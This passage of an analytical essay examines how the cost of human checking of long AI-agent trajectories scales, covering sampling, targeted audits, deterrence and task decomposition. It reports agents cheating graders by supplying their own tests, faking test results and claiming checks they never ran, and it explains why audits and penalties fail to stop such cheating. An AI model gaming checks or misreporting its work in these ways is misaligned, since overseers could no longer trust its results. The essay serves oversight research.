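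In the worked case, a fixed budget of $1 billion pays for 100 hours of checking per trajectory. If the trainer needs scores in less than 100 working hours, the turnaround limit is reached first. Otherwise, the cost limit is. D and α do not affect the order, because both limits apply to the same growing number of hours per check.

With spot-checking, evaluation can exceed the deadline before it exceeds the budget. If people check only 1% of attempts, the same money pays for 10,000 hours per checked trajectory, or five years of one person's work, which is too long for any training schedule. At D = 3.6, the cost crossover comes two years later, but the deadline for a single trajectory does not change.

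### Earlier models of feedback cost

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a similar formula for a different cost. She was estimating how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. Her formula is

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation that the model uses per subjective second, which is a second of experience at human pace. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether one version of the model does better than a slightly different one. K × P^α is the number of such stretches of experience that a model with P parameters needs. (Her α describes how data requirements grow with the size of the model and has nothing to do with the checking exponent.)

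Of all her inputs, she was least sure of the effective horizon. She considered any value from one subjective second to several years plausible, and her median estimate for one family of scenarios ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations depending on the value used.

Both formulas multiply a number of attempts by their length and by a price per unit of time. Cotra's price is for computing rather than people's time, and computing gets cheaper. One of her examples is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does, with an effective horizon of one hour. For a model with 3 billion parameters, her formula requires about 65 billion hour-long samples, and she estimates that the computing would cost $200 million. Games keep score automatically, so people don't have to check the samples. If they did, at 15 minutes per sample (a ratio of 0.25), they would need 16 billion hours,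 which would cost $1.6 trillion at $100 an hour.

Cotra did consider human evaluators in one scenario, where a model spends a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel, perhaps a few hours by the clock, and a person then gives feedback on the result. She noted that with horizons of several years, training would have to run the model much faster than real time and use human interaction for only a tiny share of the data. This is the turnaround problem again, since running the model faster finishes the novel sooner but doesn't shorten the time a person needs to read it.

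She also questioned the assumption that developers must train on tasks as long as the time horizon, giving reasons why the effective horizon could be much shorter than the tasks. People may be able to reward behaviour now because they expect it to bring benefits later, as adults do when they praise children for doing homework and brushing their teeth. Skills learned on short problems may also carry over to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. If agents trained on day-long tasks kept improving at month-long ones, the developer could keep checking only day-long tasks, and with a fixed number of attempts the cost of checking would stop growing.

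One of her examples is OpenAI's Dota 2 system, which learned to play well with a horizon of only about two minutes, even though a game lasts about 20. It won largely through superb fast combat, which made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. In a month-long research project, overall strategy is a large part of what people would want to check.

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the same race for the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They compare the cost of automating work, which falls exponentially with computing power and accumulated knowledge, with the cost of verifying it, which human time and slow feedback keep high. They find a growing class of work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". They argue that companies will deploy agents there anyway, because each company gains from the output while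 others bear much of the risk. Developers may likewise continue training past the crossover date, because nothing forces them to stop when they can no longer afford the checks.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of verifiers to shrink, because automating junior work removes the practice through which people become experts, and existing experts turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. The decline could be serious over a generation, but it hardly changes the crossover date. If the hours that qualified people can supply fell by 10% a year, the crossover in the worked case would come less than a month earlier at D = 3.6.

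The formula leaves out the value of the work, which their comparison includes. A customer who delegates a task twice as long usually gets something worth about twice as much, so if r stays at 0.25, checking remains affordable at any length. A trainer, however, may discard the work and keep only the score, which is a single number whether the task takes an hour or a month. If developers could sell what their agents produce during training, or set the evaluation budget as a share of what their agents earn, the budget might grow nearly as fast as the checking cost.

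The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a crossover for doing the work, which METR calls the "expenditure horizon". It is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR's careful checks showed that the apparent gains of two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random noise, so the results needed checking even though the contest was scored by time.

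No published projection appears to give a date when the cost of human evaluation of agents' trajectories will exceed a training budget. The dates here therefore can't be compared with an independent forecast, and each depends on its inputs being correct.

The record of similar forecasts suggests that the growth rates are the main concern. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of Cotra's model, reports that she underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Cotra made new forecasts early in 2026. The longest measured time horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. By November the best models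 had a time horizon of about a working week. The calculations with D = 7 use the same trend since 2019.

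## Checking only a sample of the work

A developer who doesn't have the resources to check everything can check a sample, either by picking some of the thousands of trajectories in a training run and checking those from start to finish, or by reading only parts of each trajectory. Sampling whole trajectories works well as the number of attempts grows, but each sampled trajectory still takes longer to check as tasks get longer. Reading only parts reduces the amount to check in each trajectory, but it works only for some kinds of fault.

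### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose that a share q of the trajectories contains a certain fault, such as a faked test result, and that people check n trajectories at random. The chance that all n are free of the fault is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of finding at least one case is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Solving for the number of checks gives

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q)

If 1 in every 1,000 trajectories has a fault, reviewers need to check 2,995 trajectories to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty one. For a 95% chance, the number of checks needed is about three divided by the fault rate.

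The total number of trajectories does not appear in the formula, so a developer that makes ten times as many attempts can keep the same confidence with almost the same number of checks. A smaller run needs slightly fewer because no trajectory is checked twice. About 2,950 checks are enough for a run of 100,000 attempts, and about 2,990 for a run of a million.

Each check still costs more as tasks get longer. The table illustrates this with the checking ratio of 0.25 and the rate of $100 an hour from the worked case for spring 2026. At that ratio, a check takes four hours for a 16-hour task and 125 hours for a 500-hour task.

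| Fault rate | Checks for a 95% chance | Cost at 16 hours | Cost at 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $12,000 | $360,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $120,000 | $3.7 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $1.2 million | $37 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $12 million | $370 million |

If time horizons double every four months, agents will go from 16-hour to 500-hour tasks in about 20 months, and every cost in the table will grow 31-fold. Looking for a 1-in-1,000 fault would then take nearly 190 people a full year. A large laboratory could still pay for that, so a lower spot-check rate delays the cost crossover, but it doesn't stop costs from growing.

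A sample with a 95% chance of catching at least one case of a fault can still miss most of the others. In a run of 100,000 attempts, a 1-in-1,000 fault occurs about 100 times, and 3,000 checks find three of those cases on average. The other 97 go undetected, and their rewards are left unchanged. If the 3,000 checks find no faults, the developer can conclude only that the fault rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, which still allows for up to 100 cases. That number may be acceptable if the fault is untidy code, but far too high if it is deleted customer data.

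Evaluators also miss things. If they notice the fault with probability s when it is in front of them, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − s × q)^n

At s = 0.5, finding the 1-in-1,000 fault takes about 6,000 checks. If faults are harder to spot in longer trajectories, s falls as tasks grow, and the developer needs more checks as well as longer ones. If s fell from 0.8 to 0.4 between 16-hour and 500-hour tasks, the cost would grow 62-fold instead of 31-fold. The formula also assumes that another check might catch a fault that earlier checks missed. If no available evaluator can recognise the fault, s is zero and no number of checks will find it.

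Evaluators can also raise false alarms. If they wrongly object to 1% of clean trajectories, 3,000 checks produce about 30 false alarms and three real cases, and someone has to tell them apart. The false alarm rate could be much higher. In METR's study, maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that projects had already accepted. At that rate, the same checks would produce more than 900 false alarms along with the three real cases.

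### Reading parts of one trajectory

A reviewer who reads a random tenth of a record has a 10% chance of reading any particular step. Some faults, like the dropped data in the earlier example, are visible only by comparing two steps that are far apart. The reviewer has about a 1% chance of reading both steps, or about 0.1% if the fault involves three. To have a 50% chance of catching a two-step fault, the reviewer has to read about 70% of the record.

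*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows how few of an agent's actions may matter. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague over the company chat where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was using an administrator's account, which it renamed to match the colleague's name. It then sent its question to a different person and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

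A reviewer who reads ten of the 98 actions at random has a 19% chance of seeing at least one of those two, and a less than 1% chance of seeing both. About eight of the ten will show the agent waiting. The reviewer will notice that the agent got stuck, but probably won't learn why it got stuck or that an administrator's account now has the wrong name.

Reading from the start works better than reading at random, at least for finding where an error began. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the main set of runs, half of the errors began within the first 18% of the record, and the failure typically showed only after another 67% of the run. Someone who reads the first 18% would cover the point where half of these errors began, while someone who reads the same amount at random would cover it for only 18% of them.

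However, someone who reads past an error may not recognise it. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in only 32 of those was that evidence already there when the error was made. No person checked the reliability of the annotations, and most of the runs were short, with medians of 9 and 33 steps in the two main groups. All the runs failed, so they don't show where the errors are in work that looks successful.

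Software could instead pick out the actions that changed something outside the agent. In the run with the renamed account, that would have reduced 98 actions to the two that mattered. But in 92 of the 95 annotated runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the software would have found nothing for a person to read. Most of the errors in those runs were wrong decisions and invented facts, which spread through the agents' plans and beliefs.

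Reading random steps from an agent's record can catch bad habits, provided each bad step is recognisable without the rest of the record. If 5% of the steps show the same bad practice, such as claiming to have run a check that the agent never ran, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the record has 1,000 steps or 100,000. Reviewers therefore don't have to read more as tasks get longer, whereas they do when they sample whole trajectories.

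### Training on partly observed rewards

When people check only a sample of an agent's work, the training algorithm has no human score for the rest. For this case, Amodei and colleagues propose semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an idea they credit to an informal essay by Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper. The agent's reward is revealed on only a few attempts, but it still has to do well on every attempt. The checked attempts may be chosen at random, or the agent may request feedback where it would learn most.

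The simplest approach is to train only on the checked attempts, which Amodei and colleagues expected to be very slow. Algorithms that compare attempts at the same task have a further problem. For example, if an agent makes 64 attempts at each task and people check a random 1% of all attempts, about 87% of the tasks will have at most one checked attempt, which leaves nothing to compare. The developer could instead check all 64 attempts on 1% of the tasks, but then the agent learns from far fewer tasks. Either way, an average over 1% of the scores is about ten times as noisy as an average over all of them.

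A missing score is different from a score of zero. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes sparse rewards, which the agent always sees but are rarely informative, from rewards the agent does not see at all. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested the difference with a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earned a point for watering a dry plant and lost 0.2 points each time it chose to see its reward for a step. When the algorithm treated unseen rewards as zero, the robot chose to see its reward at every step throughout training. With a reward model filling in the missing values, it soon stopped doing so and still watered the plants.

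The reward model also carried over to places where nobody was checking. In another version, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of a room, but it learned to water plants properly in both halves. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the right half, where the robot lost a point for watering one but never saw the loss. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although the two looked different in its input.

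More cautious training reduced this kind of mistake. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the same observations, repeatedly drew ten of them, and optimised the robot's behaviour for the most pessimistic of the ten. The robot then watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about a fifth as often, without neglecting the ordinary ones. Training agents this cautiously could also make them avoid good but unusual solutions.

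The cactus problem comes from a gap in what people check, and a developer can create such a gap by accident. Long trajectories take the most effort to check, so a developer may be tempted to check mainly short ones. The reward model's judgments of faults that occur only in long work would then be guesses.

Random selection avoids a gap between checked and unchecked work. In what Christiano calls counterfactual oversight, people evaluate an attempt only if it is randomly selected after the agent has acted. The agent is trained on the evaluated attempts, and this training continues as long as the system is in use. If the agent cannot predict which attempts will be selected, the checked attempts do not differ systematically from the unchecked ones, so an agent that does well on the checked attempts should do equally well on the rest.

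That guarantee is about averages. If a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 cases, 3,000 random checks will give the reward model about three examples of it. That may be too few for the model to learn what the fault looks like, especially if it takes a different form each time.

The automatic record of training cannot make up for missing checks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a model that learns from an automatic checker, such as a set of tests, which sometimes accepts wrong answers. If the checker would accept the same answers whether all of them were right or some were wrong, the prompts, answers, scores and weight updates would be the same in both cases, so no analysis of them could show which case was true. An audit that reveals whether an answer is really correct adds the missing information. In an experiment with a small language model on a toy task,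 97.2% of answers were correct when Moya and colleagues audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study how many checks are worth making. An agent repeatedly chooses among several actions with unknown average rewards, and it incurs a fixed penalty each time it looks at the reward. The best strategy is to look at first and then stop for good, because information is less useful when fewer choices remain. In the worst case, the loss compared with always choosing the best action grows as n^(2/3) over n choices, instead of n^(1/2) when looking carries no penalty. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 for a million choices.

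Krueger and colleagues also point out that an agent should never use resources to learn the value of a situation it cannot avoid, such as the opening position in chess. For the same reason, reviewers who check set-up steps that every attempt includes learn little about which attempt was better.

Their advice to stop checking doesn't apply to AI agents, though, because it assumes that the rewards of the available actions never change. An agent in training keeps finding new ways to do its tasks, and each new generation takes on longer ones. Judgements of last year's agents on day-long tasks may be of little use in predicting how well this year's agents do week-long tasks, so the developer has to keep checking.

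### Deterrence

Spot checks can also work by making misconduct a bad bet. Game theorists study this in inspection games, where an inspector can afford to check only some of the time. Let g be the gain from breaking a rule, p the probability of a check, and F the loss if a check catches the violation. A rational violator is deterred when

p × F > g

If checks catch only a share s of violations, the left side becomes p × s × F. In theory, an inspector can check less often by raising the penalty. At a check rate of 1%, a penalty just over 100 times the gain is enough if checks catch every violation.

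Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, ran an experiment whose rewards fit this formula. They trained a small language model on programming problems with a grader that the model could fool by supplying its own test function. An audit consisted of running the problem's real tests. An attempt that passed the grader scored 3.5 points, an ordinary failure 0.5, and a cheat caught by an audit −2.5. On a problem that the model can't solve, cheating therefore gains 3 points, and getting caught costs 6. The audits covered about a third of the attempts that passed, and

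0.33 × 6 ≈ 2 < 3

so the condition fails. A rational agent would cheat unless the audit rate were above one half. The model's behaviour was consistent with this. At the start, about 24% of its attempts were cheats, and with audits of random passing attempts the share in the last ten training steps was between 46% and 56%.

The agreement may be partly luck, because a model in training does not weigh up p and F. The audit rate affects it only through the scores of past attempts, and each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A cheat that no audit catches therefore makes further cheating more likely, however severe the penalty would have been.

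The algorithm can also cancel a larger penalty. Many versions divide each attempt's advantage by the spread of scores in its group, and Li and colleagues' version did so for the programming problems. Take 16 attempts at a problem, of which one is a cheat and 15 are honest failures. If the cheat gets through, its advantage is +3.75. If an audit catches it, its advantage is −3.75, whether the penalty is one point or a million, because a larger penalty also widens the spread. The average push on the cheat is

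3.75 × (1 − p) − 3.75 × p = 3.75 × (1 − 2p)

which is negative only if audits catch more than half of the cheats. At a check rate of 1%, the algorithm strengthens cheating almost as much as with no checks at all, and no penalty can change that.

An extreme penalty for one cheat can reinforce other cheats in the same group. Li and colleagues show that as one attempt's score falls towards minus infinity, the advantages of all the others, including cheats that no audit caught, approach the same small positive value, which is +0.25 in a group of 16.

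Without the division by the spread, the expected update does depend on p × F, and in this example it starts to discourage cheating at the same value of p × F at which a rational agent would stop. But rare, huge penalties make the updates erratic, and common safeguards, such as limits on the size of an update, again weaken the penalties' effect. In a second task, Li and colleagues enlarged the penalty to make up for auditing only 28% of passing attempts. Cheating fell, but the models ended up 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than those trained with targeted audits.

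### Random and targeted checks

METR already concentrates its human checks on suspicious runs when it measures time horizons. An evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task. METR uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. The whole evaluation, including repeated runs when something breaks, typically takes at least one to two weeks.

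Targeting checks can greatly reduce the number of trajectories people must read to find faulty ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 trajectories are faulty, and a flagging method catches 80% of the faulty trajectories and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. People would then have 2,078 trajectories to read, 80 of them faulty. The same number of random checks would find about two.

The 20 faults the method missed are now harder to find. They are spread over nearly 98,000 unflagged trajectories, so a 95% chance of finding even one takes roughly 14,000 random checks, six or seven times the number of flagged trajectories. If the missed faults share a cause, such as a way of cheating that the method does not recognise, training can keep rewarding them while the flagged cases decline, and the developer may think the problem is going away.

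Flagged trajectories are also unrepresentative. In the example, almost 4% of them are faulty, compared with 0.1% of all trajectories. A reward model trained only on flagged trajectories will overestimate how often work is bad unless the developer gives those examples less weight.

Li and colleagues chose which problems to audit without judging what the attempts contained. They counted how many attempts at each problem passed the initial grader and audited the problems with the fewest passes first. Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten training steps in all three repetitions. When they audited problems in random order, with the same penalty and the same share of passes to audit, between 36% and 52% of attempts were still cheats at the end. The targeted method also needed about half as many audits, because fewer cheats meant fewer passes to check.

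It works because of how the algorithm rewards a pass. If k of K attempts pass and the rest fail with the same score, each pass has an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k))

If only one of 16 attempts at a problem passes, that pass gets a weight of 3.75 in training, whereas if 12 pass, each gets only 0.56. A cheat that is the only pass therefore strengthens cheating almost seven times as much as a cheat among 12 passes, so auditing it prevents more damage. The penalty for a caught cheat still has to be severe enough. When a caught cheat scored the same as an ordinary failure, auditing the problems with the fewest passes did no better than auditing at random.

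The same rule could direct human reviewers to attempts that passed the automatic tests when most other attempts at the same task failed. The evidence for this is indirect. The experiments used models with three and four billion parameters, software that Li and colleagues assumed was reliable did the audits, and about a quarter of the attempts were cheats from the start. No one has tested whether the method suppresses a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

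Combining targeted and random checks seems safest. The targeted checks find most of the known problems, and the random ones give an unbiased estimate of what remains. Pilditch and colleagues use this combination to recheck their AI judges' labels, selecting those with low confidence or disagreement and adding random spot checks. When people do the checking, the random sample should include long trajectories in proportion to their number, even though they take up most of the hours. In a sample with nine one-hour tasks for every 500-hour task, the long tasks would account for 98% of the checking time.

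## Splitting long tasks into pieces people can check

Decomposition splits a long task, or the evaluation of it, into pieces short enough for a person to check, whereas sampling whole trajectories leaves each one as long as before. How much time decomposition saves depends on whether people check all the pieces or only a few.

### A 160-hour task as a tree

A task that would take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks, can be split in half repeatedly until each piece is about an hour long. Correct pieces may still not fit together, so reviewers have to check each piece and each join between two neighbouring parts. Joining 160 pieces two at a time takes 159 joins, which makes 319 checks in all. For n pieces, the total is 2n − 1.

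A reviewer could instead start at the top, pick the more doubtful half at each level, and continue down to a single piece. With 160 pieces, following one path takes about eight checks, because log₂ 160 is about 7.3.

The table assumes that each piece and each join takes 15 minutes to check. The second column shows the time for one reviewer who doesn't split the work, with r = 0.25 and α = 1.

| Task length | Unsplit | Every piece and join | One path |
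|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours (31 checks) | 1.25 hours (5 checks) |
| 160 hours | 40 hours | 80 hours (319 checks) | About 2 hours (8 or 9 checks) |
| 2,000 hours | 500 hours | 1,000 hours (3,999 checks) | 3 hours (12 checks) |

Checking the whole tree takes twice as long as checking the work unsplit, and α is still 1. In the worked case with D = 3.6, the extra checking time would bring the cost crossover forward from 17 months to 13. Splitting does shorten turnaround, though. Eighty people could do four checks each and finish checking the 160-hour task in an hour, or about two hours if each join had to wait for the verdicts below it. One reviewer would need a full week.

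Following a path adds only one check each time the task doubles. This makes α about 0.15 between 160 and 2,000 hours, and it keeps falling as tasks grow. At D = 3.6, a budget that doubles every year would never run out if α were 0.3 or below. Even a fixed budget of $100 million, which lasted five months in the worked case, would last more than ten years.

But a path is useful only if it leads to the fault. A path chosen at random reaches any given piece about once in 160 tries. A reviewer who must pick the half containing the fault eight times in a row, and is right 90% of the time at each step, reaches the fault in 43% of cases. Choosing the path requires a more reliable method, and one proposal is to have two AI systems debate where the fault is.

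The 15 minutes per join is also optimistic. The reviewer at the top can judge how two 80-hour halves fit together in that time only by relying on short descriptions of them. In the earlier example, the first review to cover both the data dropped on the second day and the results table from the fifth is the join for the first 40 hours, and by then the summary may have left out the dropped data. Reading both halves in full at every join would raise the total to more than 300 hours.

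### False alarms

More checks give reviewers more chances to object to something harmless. If they wrongly object to 1% of sound pieces and joins, 96% of flawless trajectories will get at least one objection over 319 checks (1 − 0.99^319). Reducing that to 5% would require a false alarm rate of about one in 6,200 checks. On a path of eight checks, reviewers with the same 1% rate would flag only 8% of flawless trajectories.

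Counting reviewers' objections instead of rejecting work at the first one helps little. A flawless trajectory gets 3.2 objections on average, while one with a single real fault, which reviewers catch nine times out of ten, gets 4.1. Chance typically moves either count by nearly two, which is more than the difference between them.

If reviewers ask for a second opinion only when somebody objects, this adds about three checks to the 319. If both reviewers must support an objection for it to stand, and their mistakes are independent, only 3% of flawless trajectories are still flagged. But more faults get through, because two reviewers who each notice 90% of faults both notice only 81%. Reviewers' mistakes are also often correlated, because an unusual but sound decision tends to look wrong to everyone. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first's false alarms, 80% of flawless trajectories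 are still flagged.

Three people could check everything and go with the majority. If their mistakes were independent, they would catch 97% of faults and flag 9% of flawless trajectories. They would also spend about 240 hours checking, longer than it takes to do the task.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Researchers proposed supervising hard work through easy pieces years before agents could do long tasks. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called their version iterated amplification. A person, H, gets a question that is too hard to answer alone and can delegate parts of it to copies of the current model, X. Four processes run side by side:

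1. H asks a subquestion and a copy of X answers it. After a fixed number of these, H answers the original question.
2. Another model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers.
3. That model takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X trains on those answers until it can give them without help, which makes its copies more useful to H.

To choose between two designs for a public transit system, for example, a person might ask how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong, and then split the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. The split can be inefficient as long as it produces a somewhat better answer than the AI gives alone.

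Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of problems being split up, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of labelled examples. If that carried over to real work, the human effort needed would depend on how hard it is to learn to split that kind of task, and hardly at all on how long the tasks are.

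However, a fixed algorithm stood in for the human, H, so the experiments didn't test whether people can split real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. The finished model also doesn't use the tree of subtasks and may solve the problem in a completely different way, so people who supervised the splitting haven't checked how the agent solves the task.

Recursive reward modelling splits up the evaluation of a task rather than the task itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) gives the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. The user evaluates the novel with help from assistants that summarise the plot, report on character development and check the grammar, rather than reading all of it. People trained these assistants on those narrower jobs, and the assistants then help to train the next, more capable agent.

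Splitting by aspect helps people catch faults that are spread thinly through the whole work, which a split by length would scatter across the pieces. The aspects have to cover everything that matters, because the agent may do badly on any that nobody assesses. Leike and colleagues left open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow or fade from one round to the next. A longer novel doesn't need more aspects, but the assistants do a larger share of the evaluation.

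### Labelling every step

Process supervision gives feedback on each step instead of only on the result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each line of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a reward model to predict them. Out of many attempts at each test problem, the one this reward model scored highest was correct 78% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams the figure was 73%, compared with 64% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

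The labels show where the mistakes are, but they don't reduce how much people have to read. Lightman and colleagues point out that when a final answer isn't easy to check, people have to find a solution's first mistake anyway to judge it. They did save labour by showing people wrong solutions that the reward model had rated highly, which they estimate made each label worth 2.6 ordinary ones. At D = 3.6, a one-off saving of that size delays the cost crossover by five months.

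The solutions Lightman and colleagues used had about 11 labelled steps each. The agent that reproduced research papers averaged 733 turns, so labelling every turn of 75,000 such attempts would take about 55 million labels. Scores also become harder to interpret, because Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. At 99% per step, a solution with 11 steps scores 0.90 and a trajectory with 733 steps scores 0.0006.

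It is often unclear what counts as a correct step for an agent. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers therefore estimate an action's value from how the attempt turns out. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge steps by rewarding it only for predicting outcomes correctly. This avoids the cost of human labels, but step scores that come from outcomes are likely to miss the same problems that outcome checks miss, such as skipped confirmations. Agents can also learn to exploit the reward model's errors, a risk that *VeriGate* (2026) cites as a reason not to rely mainly on such scores.

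### Summarising books

The most informative early test with people used novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books far too long for the model to read at once. Software cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until it had one summary of the book. It also saw earlier summaries from the same level to help it follow the story. People compared alternative summaries of one part at a time, checking them only against the text the model had summarised.

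Reading a whole book took these people more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took another hour. Together, that was over 50 times as long as one part of the split task took. In the time they needed for 100,000 judgements and sample summaries of parts, they could have read and summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

This saving came from checking only a few parts of each book and relying on the model to apply what it had learned to the rest. Checking all 200 passages would have taken over 13 hours, slightly longer than reading the book, because each passage took about 2.5 minutes to read and comparing two summaries of it took another 1.5. Checking only a few parts worked fairly well. Models trained only on the first group of passages and their joint summary, at most 14 of roughly 220 parts, did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level.

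Wu and colleagues still needed people to read whole books to judge the summaries. Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven and more than 15% scored five, but on average they were significantly worse than human ones. The model's book summaries also scored lower than its summaries of individual parts, because errors accumulated as it combined those parts.

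Some of the errors came directly from the splitting. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model was given too little of the chapter to make this clear, so it reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worry that the method could miss love or resentment that builds up through details too minor for a chapter summary. An agent's misconduct could likewise build up through steps that each seem too minor to report.

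### Judges who see one step each

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each of them sees only one step of it. Ought called the general idea of dividing up reasoning this way "factored cognition". According to Owain_Evans on the forum LessWrong, the aim was to use human participants, without machine learning, to learn whether amplification and related schemes are viable.

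An expert read a film review, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. However, Ought chose the cut-offs for this result afterwards, and with more ordinary cut-offs, 40% of the accepted claims were false. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

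These arguments had only about four steps, so rejecting 14 of 24 true claims corresponds to a false alarm rate of roughly 19% per step if mistakes are independent, compared with the 1% assumed above. At 19%, almost no flawless trajectory would pass 319 checks. The method also used about 32 judgements for each claim about a one-page review, which a person could read in a few minutes.

Ought examined nine false claims that the method accepted under one choice of cut-offs. In eight, judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. Ought expected deeper trees and better instructions to help, and they might, but any method that hands out pieces will have difficulty catching missing evidence, because no piece contains it.

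### Tests on agents' work

Recent experiments with agents mostly test whether structure helps people find faults in a single record. Without help, participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) looked at the final screen and, if something was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning rather than searching them as a tree. In three trials with the cooking game Overcooked, they saw that the result was wrong but could not find the first error. The most frequent fault was an agent describing one action and carrying out another, which a tree of summaries based on the agent's own descriptions would hide.

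Summaries still help. In the user study for *DiLLS* (2026), people found more failures in a fixed time when they could move between layers showing plans, actions and single operations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in its user studies that people miss errors in long lists of steps, but that grouping the steps can hide mistakes in how the agent carried them out. The researchers therefore let users move from a high-level outline down to the details. Users became more confident, but it is unclear whether that confidence leads them to worse decisions.

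*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) comes closest to checking a path. It uses a language model to look for the decisive error in a failed run, either one step at a time or by binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the log where the error could be. Binary search would take seven choices for the agent that spent most of its 98 actions waiting. But if the model has to read the remaining part of the log before each choice, it reads 98 entries, then 49, then about 25, for a total of nearly 200. Binary search therefore reduces the number of decisions but not the amount of reading, unless good summaries already exist.

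These searches also begin with a run that is known to have failed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. A trainer checking whether a successful run was sound has no such step to look for. No published experiment appears to have had people check weeks of an agent's work piece by piece, so the low α for a path is still theoretical.

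### Whether long tasks can be split at all

METR counts a task as long only if it "can't be trivially split into independent pieces", so the measured growth in time horizons is on tasks that are hard to split. On this view, splitting helps with jobs like Cursor's migration, which may be largely repetitive, but not with the tasks the projection is based on.

That objection applies to doing the work, but checking may be easier to split. An agent can't start its fifth fix until the fourth has revealed the next problem. Once the work is finished, the record contains both fixes, so two reviewers can check them at the same time. Similarly, a proof may take one mathematician months to find, but ten colleagues can check a page each if every page states which results it uses from the others.

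*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes a measurement that could help settle this. It divides a long task into stages with their own acceptance conditions, such as finding the bug, changing the data model and passing the integration tests, and starts the agent at each stage with the earlier stages already complete. If an agent passes each of four stages 90% of the time and the stages are independent, about 66% of full runs should succeed. If far fewer do, the acceptance conditions are missing problems that arise between stages.

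Debugging supports the reply fairly well. A reviewer who has the code before and after a fix, the error message and the test results can usually judge whether the fix works. But whether the fix was sensible may depend on what the agent had already tried. Reading that history pushes α above 1, as in the earlier example of parts that might conflict. If each review takes 15 minutes plus ten seconds for every earlier fix, α is about 1.7 between 160 and 2,000 fixes. Reviewers can avoid most of this extra reading if they see only the relevant history. Sun and colleagues have a method that might provide it by grouping evidence from the record into behaviours and linking related ones in a graph.

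Some debugging failures would still pass every local check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves outdated information and makes a plausible but wrong plan, which another agent carries out faithfully. The plan looks reasonable to its reviewer, and the code's reviewer sees that it follows the plan. Only someone who asks whether the information was current will find the fault early. That question is quick to answer, so a good checklist for each piece would catch many such failures.

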